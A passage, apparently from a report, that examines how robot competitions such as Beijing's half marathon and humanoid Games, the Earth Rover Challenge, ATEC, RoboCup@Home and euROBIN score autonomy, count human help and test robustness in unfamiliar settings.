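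Xinhua attributes the large autonomous field to the rule. The rule may well have contributed, but the number of teams also grew nearly fivefold that year and the technology improved, so the rise from a negligible share to about 40% doesn't show how many teams changed their plans because of the rule.

### What "autonomous" meant on the road

The 40% figure describes which robots entered and gives little information about how well they performed. It was 38% when registration closed, before the race. Fortune (2026), carrying an Associated Press report, attributes to Beijing E-Town the stronger statement that about 40% of the robots "navigated the course autonomously". Without finishing figures for each category, it is unclear how many of those robots finished or whether they fell more often than the steered ones.

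Autonomous robots could also receive some help. 李 (2026) reports that the rules allowed human intervention in four situations, but does not list them. Operators of remotely controlled robots had to stay in their vehicles unless leaving was absolutely necessary. A judge followed each robot in a golf cart and recorded rule violations, battery swaps and penalty time. Readers could answer most questions about human help from the judges' notes, but the official account of the race includes none of those notes.

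Three accounts of a crash near the finish do not establish which Honor robot fell, because the company had several robots in the race and at least two shared the name Lightning. China Daily's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon* reports that Lightning, which it identifies as the winning robot, hit a barricade during the final sprint, fell, and completed the race after staff made adjustments. Scientific American (2026) describes a robot named Lightning that fell at a barricade and waited for its handlers to set it upright. Xinhua mentions only "an Honor humanoid" that could not stop in time and hit the safety barrier.

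If the robot that fell was the champion, and it fell before the finish line, the winning run included a human intervention. The rules may have allowed this, since a lift after a fall could easily have been one of the four permitted situations. But "won autonomously" would then mean that the robot navigated by itself, which is a weaker claim than finishing without help.

### Different rules for different events

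The second World Humanoid Robot Games ran in Beijing from 22 to 26 August 2026, with 50 events. The organisers set the rule on human control separately for each event. According to 人民網日本語版's *「完全自律走行」ロボット登場 世界人型ロボ競技大会がさらに進化* (2026), they made track events such as the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the 4 × 100 metre relay fully autonomous. In the obstacle race, they dropped the earlier adjustment for control mode to concentrate on stability over rough ground. A team could therefore use an operator in that race without a penalty, so a fast time is evidence of how well the robot moves over rough ground more than of its ability to choose a path.

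| Event | Rule on human control |
|---|---|
| 400 m, 1,500 m and 4 × 100 m relay | Fully autonomous |
| Obstacle race | No adjustment for control mode |
| Table tennis | No remote control, scripts or preset actions |
| Freestyle fighting | Human operators control the robots |

Table tennis was the event that best isolated the quality of the software. Zhang and Chen (2026) report in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* that all 12 teams used the same 1.73-metre robot, so differences in hardware could not explain the results. A player has about 0.3 seconds to see the ball, predict its path and swing. This also makes it easier to believe that the robots followed the autonomy rule, because a person watching through a camera would have very little time to react and send a command.

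In freestyle fighting, by contrast, the human contribution was part of the sport. An effective strike earned one point, and a sweep or a difficult kick earned three. A knockdown earned six points if the opponent got up within ten seconds, and otherwise decided the round. Global Times' *Real-world humanoid skills tested freestyle fighting at 2nd WHRG* (2026) describes an operator from Peking University who boxes and found that his judgment of distance and timing carried over to the ring. The fights test a robot's balance far more than a road race does, because an opponent is trying to knock it down. But a win could reflect a steady robot, a good operator or a weak opponent.

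### A fire drill in the rain

The Games also included nine practical settings, such as household cleaning, hotels and libraries. The firefighting event took place on 16 August, before the official opening, at a real fire brigade. The first Games, in 2025, had used model rooms for such events. Global Times (2026) describes a field of 23 teams, each with 30 minutes for three tasks:

1. Find two simulated hazardous substances, which the organisers had placed at random, and report their types to the judges through images.
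2. Find three open valves of different types, also chosen at random, and shut them.
3. Identify the source of a fire, find an extinguisher and spray until the fire was out.

Random placement meant that a team could not record a successful sequence of movements and replay it. Rain and changing light made it harder for the robots to recognise and handle objects. Human firefighters lit the fire and watched whether the robots used the extinguisher correctly.

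Twelve teams ran that Sunday and three finished. Global Times gives no results for the event's other 11 teams and no final ranking, so the finishing rate for the whole event may differ from 3 in 12. Each team's result came from a single run, so it is unclear whether any of the three could finish again.

Robots that fail three runs in four may still be fairly competent at each step of the job. The robots had to deal with two substances, three valves and one fire. If a robot had an 80% chance of success at each of these six steps, independently of the others, it would have about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of completing all six, which is too low to be of much use to a fire brigade. At 95% a step, the chance would be about 74%.

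UniX AI's robot was one of the finishers, but it moved more slowly than human firefighters and needed two attempts to line up its hand with the extinguisher. The team had programmed it to make up to three attempts and to stop if it detected white smoke after the first. This is a modest but useful form of robustness, because the robot checks whether its action worked.

It is less clear how much the people did. Global Times reported seeing team members in virtual-reality headsets adjusting their robots remotely shortly before their runs. It explained that such headsets let an operator guide a robot's movements in real time, but did not state whether anyone did so during a scored run. UniX AI's account suggests that at least the repeated attempts were automatic. The three finishes show that a robot could do the work in the rain, possibly with an operator's help, but not how many robots could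 have done it alone.

The drill is also a good check on how far athletic results carry over to practical work. A running robot has to balance and steer, but it doesn't have to handle objects. The Tiangong team from the Beijing Innovation Center came third in the Games' 400-metre obstacle race, and the centre's robots had already won the first half marathon. In the fire drill, the team completed one of the three tasks. It may have used a different robot there, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the result fits the expectation that success in races does not ensure success in practical tasks. Liu Shaoshan, who directs an embodied-intelligence centre in Shenzhen, told Zhang and Chen that running 100 metres in under ten seconds does not mean a robot can work reliably in a factory for eight hours.

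Some of the qualities tested by a long race could still be useful at work. Honor's engineer Du Xiaodi told the Associated Press, in a report published by PBS (2026), that structural reliability and liquid cooling might carry over to industrial robots. Overheating motors are a problem for robots that carry loads as well as those that run 21 kilometres, but neither cooling nor sturdy legs will help a robot tell one valve from another.

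### The Robot Warrior Challenge

Beijing E-Town created a separate contest for rescue and repair work, the Robot Warrior Challenge, and held it twice in 2026. The first edition took place on 18 April, the day before the half marathon, with 17 obstacles on a 3,500-square-metre site. It drew 36 teams from 19 organisations, according to *Beijing to host robotics competition in October* (Ma and Zhang, 2026). The October edition had 14 challenges on about 6,500 square metres outdoors.

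Five of the October challenges, including a broken bridge and a field of rubble, were open to every type of robot. Humanoids had four of their own, including opening a door, dealing with an explosive hazard and putting out a fire. Four-legged robots, with or without wheels, had another four, including restoring electrical power. Humanoids could also earn extra points on a balancing course of raised posts. 千龙网's *助推机器人从“跑跳展示”转向“实战作业” 2026机器人勇士挑战赛秋季赛18日开赛* (2026) describes the scoring as a running total of points across the challenges.

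The organisers divided the field into six categories, one for each combination of three robot types and two control modes. Because remote-controlled and autonomous robots are ranked separately, no multiplier is needed, and a skilled operator cannot lower an autonomous robot's rank. However, the 29 teams that took part in October would average fewer than five per category, so a winner might beat only a few rivals.

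*2026机器人勇士挑战赛在北京亦庄举办 全国29支赛队现场“闯关”* (池, 2026) reported that during the competition a four-legged robot shifted its weight to cross the broken bridge, a humanoid picked up an extinguisher and aimed it at a simulated fire, and a wheeled four-legged robot lifted a front foot to reset a switch. These are examples of robots acting on objects, which the half marathon did not require. But they are selected successes, reported without the number of attempts or failures.

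*Robot tra macerie e missioni impossibili* (2026), from the Italian outlet Libero, names two robots that got round collapses and unexpected detours without remote help: Gangbeng L2, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the company GENISOM AI, and the humanoid Tiangong 3.0. It also reports that motors overheated under heavy loads and that batteries limited working time. The article gives no scores for either robot and does not explain how anyone confirmed that they had no remote help.

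### Who confirms that nobody helped

The winner of the April edition made the strongest claim of autonomy. X-Humanoid (2026), as the Beijing Innovation Center is known in English, announced in a press release that its Tiangong 3.0 had completed the course with no human intervention, remote control or preset scripts. It added that most other robots had needed remote assistance, preset routes or help on site. 李 and colleagues also reported an autonomous win, but their account follows the company's closely and describes no independent check.

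The claim may be true. X-Humanoid had its own engineers beside the course and knew what its robot was doing. But it also had a commercial interest in the claim and was less able to know how its rivals' robots worked. To check the claim, outsiders would need a record from the judges of every command, touch and reset for every team.

Observers cannot produce that record just by watching the robot. They can easily see a person with a controller beside the track, but not an operator sending the same commands wirelessly from another building. A legal analysis of the World Humanoid Robot Games in National Law Review (2026) raises the possibility of hidden human assistance and notes that teams had to provide their own network connections. It is harder for organisers to monitor a network they do not run. At the DARPA Triage Challenge, by contrast, the organisers supplied the network.

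To check for remote control, judges could require a robot to run with its wireless link switched off, apart from an emergency stop. If a team needs the link for video or safety, the judges could log the traffic and compare it with the robot's movements. To check for preset scripts, they could, for example, move the valves after the team has finished its preparations. The fire drill's random placement partly tested for such scripts, but it could not rule out a remote operator.

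Rewarding autonomy encourages teams to develop it but also to overstate it, so the need for checking grows with the reward. In the half marathon, entering a robot as remotely controlled would add ten minutes to a raw time of 50 minutes, a penalty the team could avoid by hiding its operator. In the Games' fully autonomous races, a team that hid its operator could win a medal with an ineligible run.

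### Whether public failures are useful

Organisers and engineers in Beijing often defended these events by arguing that failures are valuable. Jin Chenran, of the Tiangong team that completed one firefighting task, told Global Times that every real-world failure yields data that helps to make humanoid robots practical. For example, he said, a team can investigate why its robot failed to recognise an object or how the planning system chose the wrong path, and use the recordings to improve its algorithms and train its models. Zhao Weidong, of the Games' organising committee, accepted that many of the simulated jobs were still at an early stage, but considered them an important source of data and testing.

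Competitors in the Robot Warrior Challenge made a similar case. In an article from the newspaper 北京青年报, republished by 千龙网, Lou Yufeng, chief technology officer of a Shenzhen company with a wheeled four-legged robot, said that a realistic course exposes weaknesses in algorithms and hardware that ideal laboratory conditions conceal. He said this helps his company decide what to work on next. A school team from Beijing recorded every training session, looked for the cause of each fall, and adjusted both the robot and their own remote-control technique. Their teacher, Liu Yulin, said they were less afraid of the robot falling than of not knowing why it fell.

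A robot that misses a valve in the rain may have failed because of water on the camera, poor light, an unfamiliar valve or a badly planned arm movement. If all of these were present in a single run, the team cannot tell from that run alone which one caused the failure. The team needs the sensor recordings and commands from that moment, and then has to repeat the task while changing one condition at a time. Public events are useful for finding problems that nobody had thought to test, but most of the explanation has to come from later laboratory work.

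The benefit also goes mainly to the team that failed. Other developers and potential buyers usually see only a finishing time or a video of the fall. If organisers published the cause of each failure alongside the judges' record of human help, a fire brigade could learn more from the nine robots that did not finish that Sunday than from the three that did.

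## Outdoor courses and city pavements: ATEC 2025 and the Earth Rover Challenge

When a robot steered by an operator fell in the Beijing races, the published results did not show whether the operator, the legs or the software was at fault. The Earth Rover Challenge, first held in 2024, narrows down the causes of failure by having people and programs drive the same kind of small robot along the same city routes. ATEC 2025, held in Hong Kong, set harder physical tasks but did not include such a comparison.

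### Driving a rover over the internet

The company FrodoBots supplies the contest's four-wheeled rovers, which weigh less than 5 kg and travel at about 3 km/h, slower than most people walk. Each has front and rear cameras, a GPS receiver, motion sensors and a 4G connection, but very little computing power. The driver receives video and the rover's position over the internet and sends back commands to go forwards, reverse or turn. The driver is either a policy running on an AI team's own computers or a human gamer watching the video on a screen.

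All the rovers are therefore controlled remotely, and their autonomy depends on whether a person or a program chooses the commands. Judges could not check this by switching off the wireless link, as they could in a road race, because the rover would stop. They would have to check what is running at the other end of the link, and the published rules do not describe how.

### Missions and points

Five AI teams and five gamers took part in the first Earth Rover Challenge, held in October 2024 at IROS, a robotics conference in Abu Dhabi, though most missions took place in other cities. Under that year's rules, a mission was a series of GPS checkpoints, and a rover had to come within 15 metres of each one. That margin allowed for GPS errors, but it also let a rover register a checkpoint from the wrong side of a street.

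The organisers rated each mission's difficulty from 1 to 10. An easy mission might be 100 metres through a quiet park, and a hard one a kilometre along a crowded pavement with roads to cross. Drivers earned points equal to the rating for completing a mission. They earned nothing if the rover didn't finish or if the assistant walking behind it had to intervene. The organisers used time only to break ties, so drivers lost little by going slowly.

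The 2025 rules were more lenient. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), whose paper *GeNIE* describes that year's winning system, report that teams earned partial credit for reaching some of the checkpoints. Teams could also steer the rover by hand briefly, a limited number of times, but lost points for doing so. Partial credit changed the score from a success rate weighted by difficulty to a measure of progress. For example, a rover that got stuck after reaching nine of ten checkpoints on an 8-point mission would have earned nothing under the 2024 rules, but 7.2 points in 2025 if credit was proportional.

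### The scores in 2024 and 2025

The Earth Rover Challenge's page for its third edition lists the best scores from the first two. The last column below shows each AI score divided by the best human score from the same year.

| Edition | Best AI team | AI score | Best human score | AI as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IROS, October 2024 | Seoul National University | 15.4 | 42.0 | 37% |
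| ICRA, May 2025 | National University of Singapore | 23.78 | 30.0 | 79% |

Eight AI teams and five gamers competed in the 2025 Earth Rover Challenge. The gamers won by 6.22 points, less than the value of one hard mission. FrodoBots announced the result with the words "Humanity prevails", according to *2nd Place in the 2025 Earth Rover Challenge!*, a page by a member of the runner-up team from Tampere University in Finland.

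The organisers' chart gives the 2025 winner 57% instead of 79% because it divides the winner's score by the best human score from 2024. The two editions had different missions and probably different numbers of points on offer, so comparing scores within the same year is more meaningful.

Even the rise from 37% to 79% may overstate how much the software improved, since partial credit would have raised the AI teams' scores without any better driving. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because the organisers may already have departed from the published rules in 2024. Whole-number ratings and all-or-nothing scoring cannot produce a total of 15.4, so they may have used fractional ratings or given some partial credit.

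Wang and colleagues' system completed the 2025 contest without human intervention but missed about a fifth of the available points, so its performance would have looked perfect if judged only by the number of interventions.

### How the winning program drove

The winning system's main component is a vision model that marks which parts of the camera image the rover can drive on. Wang and colleagues trained it on 15,347 labelled outdoor scenes. The system projects the drivable area onto an overhead map and draws many possible paths across it. It merges similar paths so that the rover doesn't switch back and forth between them, then picks the path that best matches the direction of the next checkpoint.

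The team also tested the vision model on 484 images held out of training. The score was the area that the model and human labelers both marked as drivable, divided by the area that either marked. The model scored 0.93 on ordinary scenes and 0.80 on difficult ones, which included heavy rain, strong shadows and blocked views. On images from a different rover with another camera position, it scored 0.93. A version trained on a single location scored 0.87, 0.69 and 0.82 on the same three sets. Training on many places seems to have helped most where conditions were unfamiliar, although the single-location version was probably also trained on fewer images.

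These tests isolate conditions that occur together on a city street, but a program that recognises the pavement in a single image can still turn too late to stay on it.

According to the team's project page, *GeNIE*, the rover turned towards its next point, waited until the video showed that it had turned, moved one metre and planned again. If the program twice classified the rover as off the road, the rover stopped and looked in four directions, and a model that interprets images and text selected the way back. In informal field trials, this recovery routine worked about 80% of the time.

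The Tampere team combined a trained steering model with a filter that estimated the rover's heading, and relied more on the heading estimate when the camera images were poor. *Navigating the Wild* (2025), a post by a team member, warns that fitting a system too closely to "nice" scenes makes it perform worse elsewhere.

### What the human players add

A rover that drives into a hedge may have slipped, received its commands late or had a camera too poor to show the path, or its program may have misread a clear picture. Without a human baseline, an AI team could blame any failure on the rover or the network. If a person completes the same mission through the same cameras, controls and connection, the rover could physically make the journey and the video showed enough to steer by. The rover's hardware and network alone therefore cannot explain the program's failure.

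The players may have shown this for nearly every mission. Wang and colleagues report that the best AI scored 36% of the maximum possible in 2024 and 79% in 2025. These figures are almost the same as the AI's shares of the best human score, so the best player in each year probably earned all or nearly all of the available points. However, the paper may have used the best player's total as the maximum, in which case the figures would match regardless of how many of the available points that player earned.

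The organisers chose human drivers from the winners of earlier tournaments. This selection does not weaken the argument about the robot's body, because one person's success is enough to show that a mission is possible. It does affect comparisons between AI and people in general, since an average person might drive much worse than a tournament winner.

### Where the comparison weakens

The interface may have contributed to the program's failure even if a person succeeded with it. A program might drive well with instant video and badly with a half-second delay, while a person copes with both. At top speed, the rover travels about 40 centimetres in half a second, enough to reach a kerb before the driver sees it. To measure the effect of delay, the organisers would have to run the same program over a faster connection as well.

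The teams and the gamers may also have had different connections. The organisers promised about 20 video frames a second in the 2024 rules, but Wang and colleagues received only three to five in 2025. They do not report the gamers' frame rate. Video travels from the rover to a team's server or a gamer's computer, so a good mobile signal at the rover doesn't guarantee equal service for both.

The human competitors may also have had more information than the AI teams. FrodoBots' public recordings of gamers' drives include sound from the rover's microphone and the gamer's voice from its speaker. A driver with sound could hear an approaching car or ask someone to step aside. The contest rules provide for AI teams to receive video and position data but do not specify whether the human competitors could listen and speak through the rover.

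The AI teams and the gamers had different advantages in practice, and it is hard to say which group was better prepared overall. In 2024, AI teams could test on remote rovers for up to 20 hours a week, received two rovers to keep and had over 2,000 hours of recorded human driving to train on. The gamers had their tournament experience and lifelong familiarity with streets. Both groups faced some new locations, but a pavement in a new city is much more familiar to a person than to a program trained on a limited set of cities.

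Conditions also changed between runs. Two rovers started each mission from the same point, a few minutes apart, and the organisers acknowledged that a quiet park could become crowded in that time. The 2024 timetable had only six remote rounds and one at the venue, so one unlucky run could noticeably change a total. Repeating each mission several times, with the person and the program taking turns to go first, would make this a paired comparison. Publishing the result of every mission with its frame rate and delay would show where people succeeded and programs did not.

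The organisers scheduled the third edition for 30 September and 1 October 2026 in Pittsburgh, with separate tracks for city streets, indoor spaces and rough terrain. A new marathon track required one policy to handle all three in sequence. The contest page was written before the event and has no results. It also gives two incompatible scoring rules. One multiplies difficulty by time, and the other adds up difficulty ratings and uses time only to break ties. A cautious program like the 2025 winner could rank quite differently depending on which rule applies.

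### ATEC 2025: stairs, watering cans and a swaying bridge

ATEC 2025 was held outdoors on the campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) on 6 and 7 December 2025. It tested balancing and picking up objects, two skills that pavement rovers do not need. In four tasks, robots had to sort scattered waste into bins; turn a tap on and off to fill a watering can, then water plants; cross arched bridges and stone steps on a field rally; and walk over a swaying bridge with unevenly spaced planks (CUHK, 2025).

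CUHK reports 12 finalists from 392 entries, but Ant Group (2025), the technology company that co-hosted the contest, reports 13 finalists. A team from Zhejiang University won the $150,000 prize.

The hosts' accounts also differ on remote control. Ant Group's press release describes a "no remote control" rule, but CUHK reports that teams received bonus points for completing tasks without it. A bonus would make little sense under a ban, so teams could probably steer their robots remotely and still score. Neither account gives the size of the bonus. If it was small, a team with a good operator could have outscored one whose autonomous program often failed.

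CUHK's *A battle of brains and bots* (2026) adds that the robots' creators stood close by, "fine-tuning controls and monitoring their performance". Adjusting a robot between runs is ordinary preparation, but doing so during a task would be an intervention. The Earth Rover rules settle such cases by specifying the penalty for help.

### Ten or twenty tries

CUHK's and Ant Group's accounts do not include how many teams completed each task. Yunhui Liu, the contest's co-chair, told the technology news site TechNode that some teams fully completed the tasks after repeated trials and that some of the best needed 10 or 20 tries. Liu's goal is for robots to perform 20% to 30% of basic human tasks with a 90% success rate, far higher than one success in 10 tries.

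His figure is hard to interpret further, because the article mentions it while discussing grasping and does not specify whether a try was one grasp or a whole task. It also does not specify who started each new try. Counting every new attempt as a try would hide the difference between a robot that recovers by picking up a watering can it dropped and one that needs a person to intervene and put the can back.

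Ant Group lists slips, misidentified objects and navigation errors among the failures. Liu said that failure rates rose significantly on uneven ground and narrow stairs, but gave no numbers. Before the contest, the robot used by CUMAE, a team of undergraduates, stumbled on the first stair in its first laboratory test and broke a leg joint. The team still finished fifth, according to CUHK's *MAE student team ranks 5th at the 5th ATEC Competition (ATEC 2025)*. Without task scores, it is unclear whether its robot had improved greatly or most of its rivals also struggled.

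If some ATEC teams steered their robots across the bridge, the organisers could have used those runs as a human baseline for autonomous runs on the same model of robot. The comparison would explain less than it does for a rover, because an operator usually tells a walking robot where to go while its own software places the feet and keeps it upright. If a steered robot falls between the planks, the cause may be a bad balance controller, unsuitable legs or a careless operator. A safe crossing by a steered robot would suggest that an autonomous one failed because it chose the wrong path or speed.

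The next edition was due to hold preliminary rounds in Shanghai, Hong Kong and Pittsburgh, according to CUHK's *Toward Real-World Embodied Intelligence*. The announcement emphasises long tasks, including hiking, clearing tables, collecting waste and crossing obstacles.

The Global Open-source AI Challenge, a different outdoor contest held in 2026, produced the kind of record that ATEC's public accounts lack. *Collision-Free Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a robot with wheels on its legs that autonomously completed a 270.9-metre course over steps, grass and stone in all six of its runs on competition day, while people and props changed between runs. With only six runs, the underlying success rate could still be as low as about 61%, by the Wilson interval. According to the team's own logs of a full run the evening before, the navigation program issued every speed command. The robot placed third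 in its task, although it was the only finalist to cover the required terrain fully autonomously.

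## Unfamiliar kitchens: the euROBIN contest and RoboCup@Home

A home robot has to open cupboards, load dishwashers and pick up objects that differ from one home to the next. RoboCup@Home is the established international contest for such robots. The European research network euROBIN held the first edition of a newer contest in Nancy, France, in November 2024, sending robots into kitchens that referees picked at random. RoboCup@Home bans remote control, while the euROBIN contest allowed it but gave teams that used it a lower score.

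### Help that the robot has to ask for

RoboCup@Home takes place every year in mock apartments. Twenty-six teams qualified for the 2026 event in Incheon, South Korea (RoboCup@Home, 2026). *RoboCup@Home Rules & Regulations* (Hart, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) sets four tasks in the apartments: welcoming guests, tidying a kitchen and laying breakfast, folding laundry, and carrying out spoken commands. A fifth task, serving customers, takes place in a restaurant.

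People may communicate with the robot only through speech and gestures, and a team that steers its robot remotely can be disqualified. The organisers supply the wireless network, ban all others, and keep everyone at least a metre away from any outside computer that a team is using. These measures make cheating harder but don't rule it out, because robots are allowed to use cloud services.

A robot that gets stuck may ask a person for help, but it has to specify what the person should do and check that it was done. The robot normally scores zero for any step a person completes, and a referee may end the run if it keeps asking. The robot has to recognise that it cannot continue, whereas in most contests a team member decides when to step in. A count of interventions would not measure this part of autonomy.

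In the restaurant task, for example, an order of two items is worth up to 1,000 points before bonuses. The robot loses 100 points for each item the barman has to hand to it, and another 100 for each item the customer has to take from its hand or tray. A robot that never grasps or puts down anything can still earn 600 points for finding the customer, taking the order and travelling between the table and the bar. The total score would not distinguish this robot from one that handles objects well but needs a guide, but the score sheet would, because it has a separate line for each kind of help.

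### How unfamiliar the place and the objects are

The restaurant task is the strictest test of how a robot handles an unfamiliar place. The location stays secret until the start, real customers may be present, and any team that maps the room in advance is disqualified. However, the task takes place only once.

Teams know much more about the apartments. They have one or two days to set up there, and the walls and the purpose of each room stay the same. The organisers may turn a table slightly between tests, and they may move a chair or half-close a door during a test.

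Hart and colleagues also grade objects by familiarity. The organisers publish a list of objects on the first setup day, and teams can then train on them. A similar object is one that a person would consider the same kind of thing as a listed object, such as an apple of another colour. An unknown object is anything else the robot could handle. Four of the listed objects, including a red Pringles can and a solved Rubik's cube, are on sale worldwide, so teams can practise with them at home. In the tidying task, a robot may pick up and put away two of these four from an easier side table instead of two objects from the dining table, but each then earns 50 points instead of 90.

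Instructions vary too. A program generates each spoken command, and a language model rewords it. A robot that asks for another wording loses 30 of the 80 points for understanding the command.

김 (2026), in *IDOLL Robotics, 로봇 의사결정 AI 'RDMM 에이전트' 공개…RoboCup 세계 정상 견인*, reports that Tidyboy, a team from Pusan National University, won RoboCup@Home in 2026 with the highest score in the contest's history. The start-up behind the robot's decision-making software is the subject of the article and has an interest in the claim. Even if the score was a record, it does not show that home robots had improved, because the contest also changed that year. According to the RoboCup@Home release notes, the organisers merged two leagues, replaced several tasks and let every team attempt the same tasks on several days. Only a team's best score on each task counts, so the extra attempts alone would tend to raise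 the totals.

### Fifteen robots in Nancy

The euROBIN organisers called their event a "coopetition", because they wanted teams to share their work as well as compete. In the months beforehand, teams uploaded 90 modules for others to use, including programs, maps and models of furniture. Serra, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability Through Cooperative Competitions*, describe three leagues:

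| League | Robots | Job | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 5 | Press, insert, probe and wrap a cable on an electronic task board | Position of the board on the table |
| Service | 7 | Fetch an object and put it down or hand it to someone | Command, object and, in later tasks, kitchen |
| Outdoor | 3 | Deliver a parcel on the ground or by air | Parcel, route and obstacles |

The service league had three kitchens, and each team chose the one it felt most confident in as its base. In the first task, the robot picked up and delivered an object within that kitchen. In the second, it picked up the object there but delivered it to a kitchen the referees selected at random. In the third, the referees chose both places. A robot might be told to take the Pringles from the cabinet in one kitchen and give them to a person in another. Teams could ask for a particular object, action or location,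 but this reduced their score for the task.

Each team had up to three ten-minute attempts at a task, and only the best one counted. Like DARPA's two-best rule in 2024, this scoring leaves out failed runs. A robot with a 30% chance of completing a task on each attempt would succeed at least once in three attempts about 66% of the time.

### The score for one milestone

The organisers divided every task into milestones, such as opening a dishwasher. The score for a completed milestone is

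M = k × l × (b × (1 + q/50) − p).

- b is the base score, which the organisers set in advance.
- q is a rating from 0 to 10 for qualities such as fluency and clarity of intent. The highest rating adds 20% to the base score.
- p is the penalty for undesirable behaviour, such as hitting furniture.
- l is a factor between 0 and 1 for the method. Full autonomy earns the most, while remote control or artificial landmarks that help the robot find its way reduce the score.
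- k is 10 if the robot used another team's module for the milestone and 1 if it didn't.

A robot scores zero for any milestone it fails to complete. In each league, an organiser and an expert referee judged success, method and penalties, and a non-expert referee gave the rating.

Suppose a milestone has a base score of 100, the robot receives a rating of 5, and it incurs a penalty of 10. The part in brackets is 100 × 1.1 − 10 = 100. If the team borrowed a module, 25% of the milestone score goes to the module's developers as a royalty. With a hypothetical factor of 0.5 for a partly steered run, four versions of the same milestone would score as follows:

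| Control | Borrowed module | Milestone score | Team keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous (l = 1) | No | 100 | 100 |
| Partly steered (l = 0.5) | No | 50 | 50 |
| Partly steered (l = 0.5) | Yes | 500 | 375 |
| Fully autonomous (l = 1) | Yes | 1,000 | 750 |

The partly steered robot with a borrowed module scores nearly four times as many points as the robot that did everything alone, and it would still score more at any factor above about 0.13. The module's developers receive 125 points, also more than the unaided team earned for completing the milestone.

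### Why the total does not measure autonomy

The formula rewards autonomy: of two teams that both borrow a module, the autonomous one keeps twice as many points. But the organisers also wanted to reward sharing, pleasant behaviour and care, and they combined all four into one score. A team with 750 points may have completed one milestone autonomously or two with an operator's help. The time multiplier for remote control in Beijing's half marathon was easier to undo because the organisers also reported the raw times. To undo this formula, a reader would need the method and the module claim for every milestone.

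The other terms also have odd effects. The tenfold reward applies to the referee's rating as well, so on an autonomous run with a borrowed module, the difference between the lowest and highest ratings is worth 200 points, twice the base score. For a collision with a 10-point penalty, an autonomous robot loses 10 points but a partly steered one loses only 5, even if the damage is the same.

Teams earned the same tenfold reward for borrowing a map of a kitchen as for borrowing a motion controller, which is much harder to transfer between robots. Serra and colleagues found that teams mostly reused data and software for perception and speech. The reward also depended largely on teams' own declarations of what they had reused. Referees and a technical committee oversaw these claims, but the organisers concede that the system was difficult to audit, and most teams wanted future contests to require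 proof of use.

Some teams complained that the scoring favoured remote control, and the organisers accept that it may sometimes have done so. One reason could be that failed attempts score nothing. Suppose a robot can open a cabinet by itself in 30% of attempts, while an operator can do it in 90%. If success is worth 100 points with full autonomy and 50 with an operator, the robot averages 30 points per attempt by itself and 45 with the operator. Having three attempts makes it more attractive to risk full autonomy, but a robot that can't open the cabinet also loses any points for fetching what is inside. Serra and colleagues recommend a separate league or separate scores for remote control, similar to the categories in Beijing's Robot Warrior Challenge.

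An autonomy factor also depends on which human actions it covers. *TCAM for Autonomous Deformable Manipulation* (2026) describes the winning system in a T-shirt-handling contest at WBCD 2026, where organisers multiplied the score for each shirt by the autonomy level that the team declared. In the final, no operator steered the robot while it picked up, loaded, aligned and smoothed a shirt. But when an attempt was clearly going wrong, the team stopped the robot and reset it to save time. A robot left alone overnight in a laundry would have to recognise failures and prepare the next attempt itself.

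### Good at finding the kitchen, poor at using it

In the service league, robots generally navigated and understood spoken commands reliably but had much more trouble handling objects. Even in the kitchens the teams had chosen, robots struggled with cabinets, drawers and dishwashers, which require a robot to coordinate its arm and body as a door swings or a drawer slides. Fully autonomous handling was rare, and several teams relied on remote control or other human help.

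Performance worsened in the second and third tasks, when referees assigned the kitchens. Success rates also fell when objects were unfamiliar, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. These findings come close to a direct measure of robustness, because the same robots did similar jobs in chosen and assigned kitchens. But the later tasks also involved different commands and often a journey between kitchens, so the change of kitchen may not explain the whole decline. Serra and colleagues don't give success rates, so the size of the decline is unclear.

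The outdoor league supports fewer conclusions because it had only one team with drones and two with ground robots. One of the ground-robot teams had major hardware failures. The ground robots often needed remote control to handle parcels, even though the parcels carried printed markers that cameras can easily recognise. Stairs and crowded areas were also a major obstacle. The drone team completed most of its deliveries, but it flew inside a safety net, where the organisers limited the number of obstacles.

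Serra and colleagues helped to organise the event, and most of them work at institutions that fielded teams. They would have had more reason to overstate the robots' abilities than their failures, so the poor results for handling objects are fairly credible. The University of Bonn's *Bonn's Domestic Service Robots Defend Their Title* (2026) gives a more favourable account of the university's own home robots, which won the RoboCup German Open in March 2026. It reports that they navigated an unfamiliar restaurant, delivered orders and took laundry out of a washing machine. These successes suggest what a leading team could do by then, but the contest and tasks were different, so they don't show how much robots had improved since the Nancy event.

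### When teams have already seen the course

The industrial robots did well at probing circuits and wrapping cables, but worse at later steps that required more precision or a response to changes on the board. The board's electronics recorded which steps a robot had completed, so success was hard to dispute. However, teams had access to the task board before the contest, and the referees were concerned that this may have encouraged solutions tailored to it.

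Placing the board randomly could not remove this concern. It tests whether a robot can find the board and adjust its movements to a new position, but the buttons and sockets keep the same layout on the board. A team could store their positions relative to one corner, and the robot could then complete much of the sequence without recognising any sockets. To detect this, the organisers could test each robot on the familiar board and then on a second one with the same parts in a different layout. A much lower score on the second board would suggest that the robot depended on the familiar layout.

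A score earned by tailoring a robot to the test, like one from DARPA's rehearsed disaster scenarios, may be a poor guide to performance in unfamiliar conditions. Tailoring is still sometimes reasonable. A factory that fits the same part ten thousand times a day may want a robot that does exactly one job, and early access gives teams a fairer chance to show what their hardware can do.

The service league had a milder version of the same problem. The shared modules included digital models of the kitchens, and the tenfold reward gave teams a strong reason to use them. Even when referees picked a kitchen at random, a robot could therefore already have a model of the cupboards. The robots still did worse in the assigned kitchens, so they would probably have found a kitchen they had no model of even harder.

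## Service robots in public places, and the people who help, obstruct or damage them

The euROBIN contest could compare its service robots because they all had similar jobs. A contest can't easily rank a robot that sweeps a station underpass against one that recommends library books. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) gave such robots a shared testing procedure instead of a shared task. Between 2023 and 2025 they evaluated three robots that anyone in Germany can buy: an Angsa litter-picking robot in a Munich park, an Adlatus sweeping robot in an underpass at Ulm's main station, and Pepper, a 1.2-metre humanoid, in Duisburg's public library.

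### Three robots, three phases

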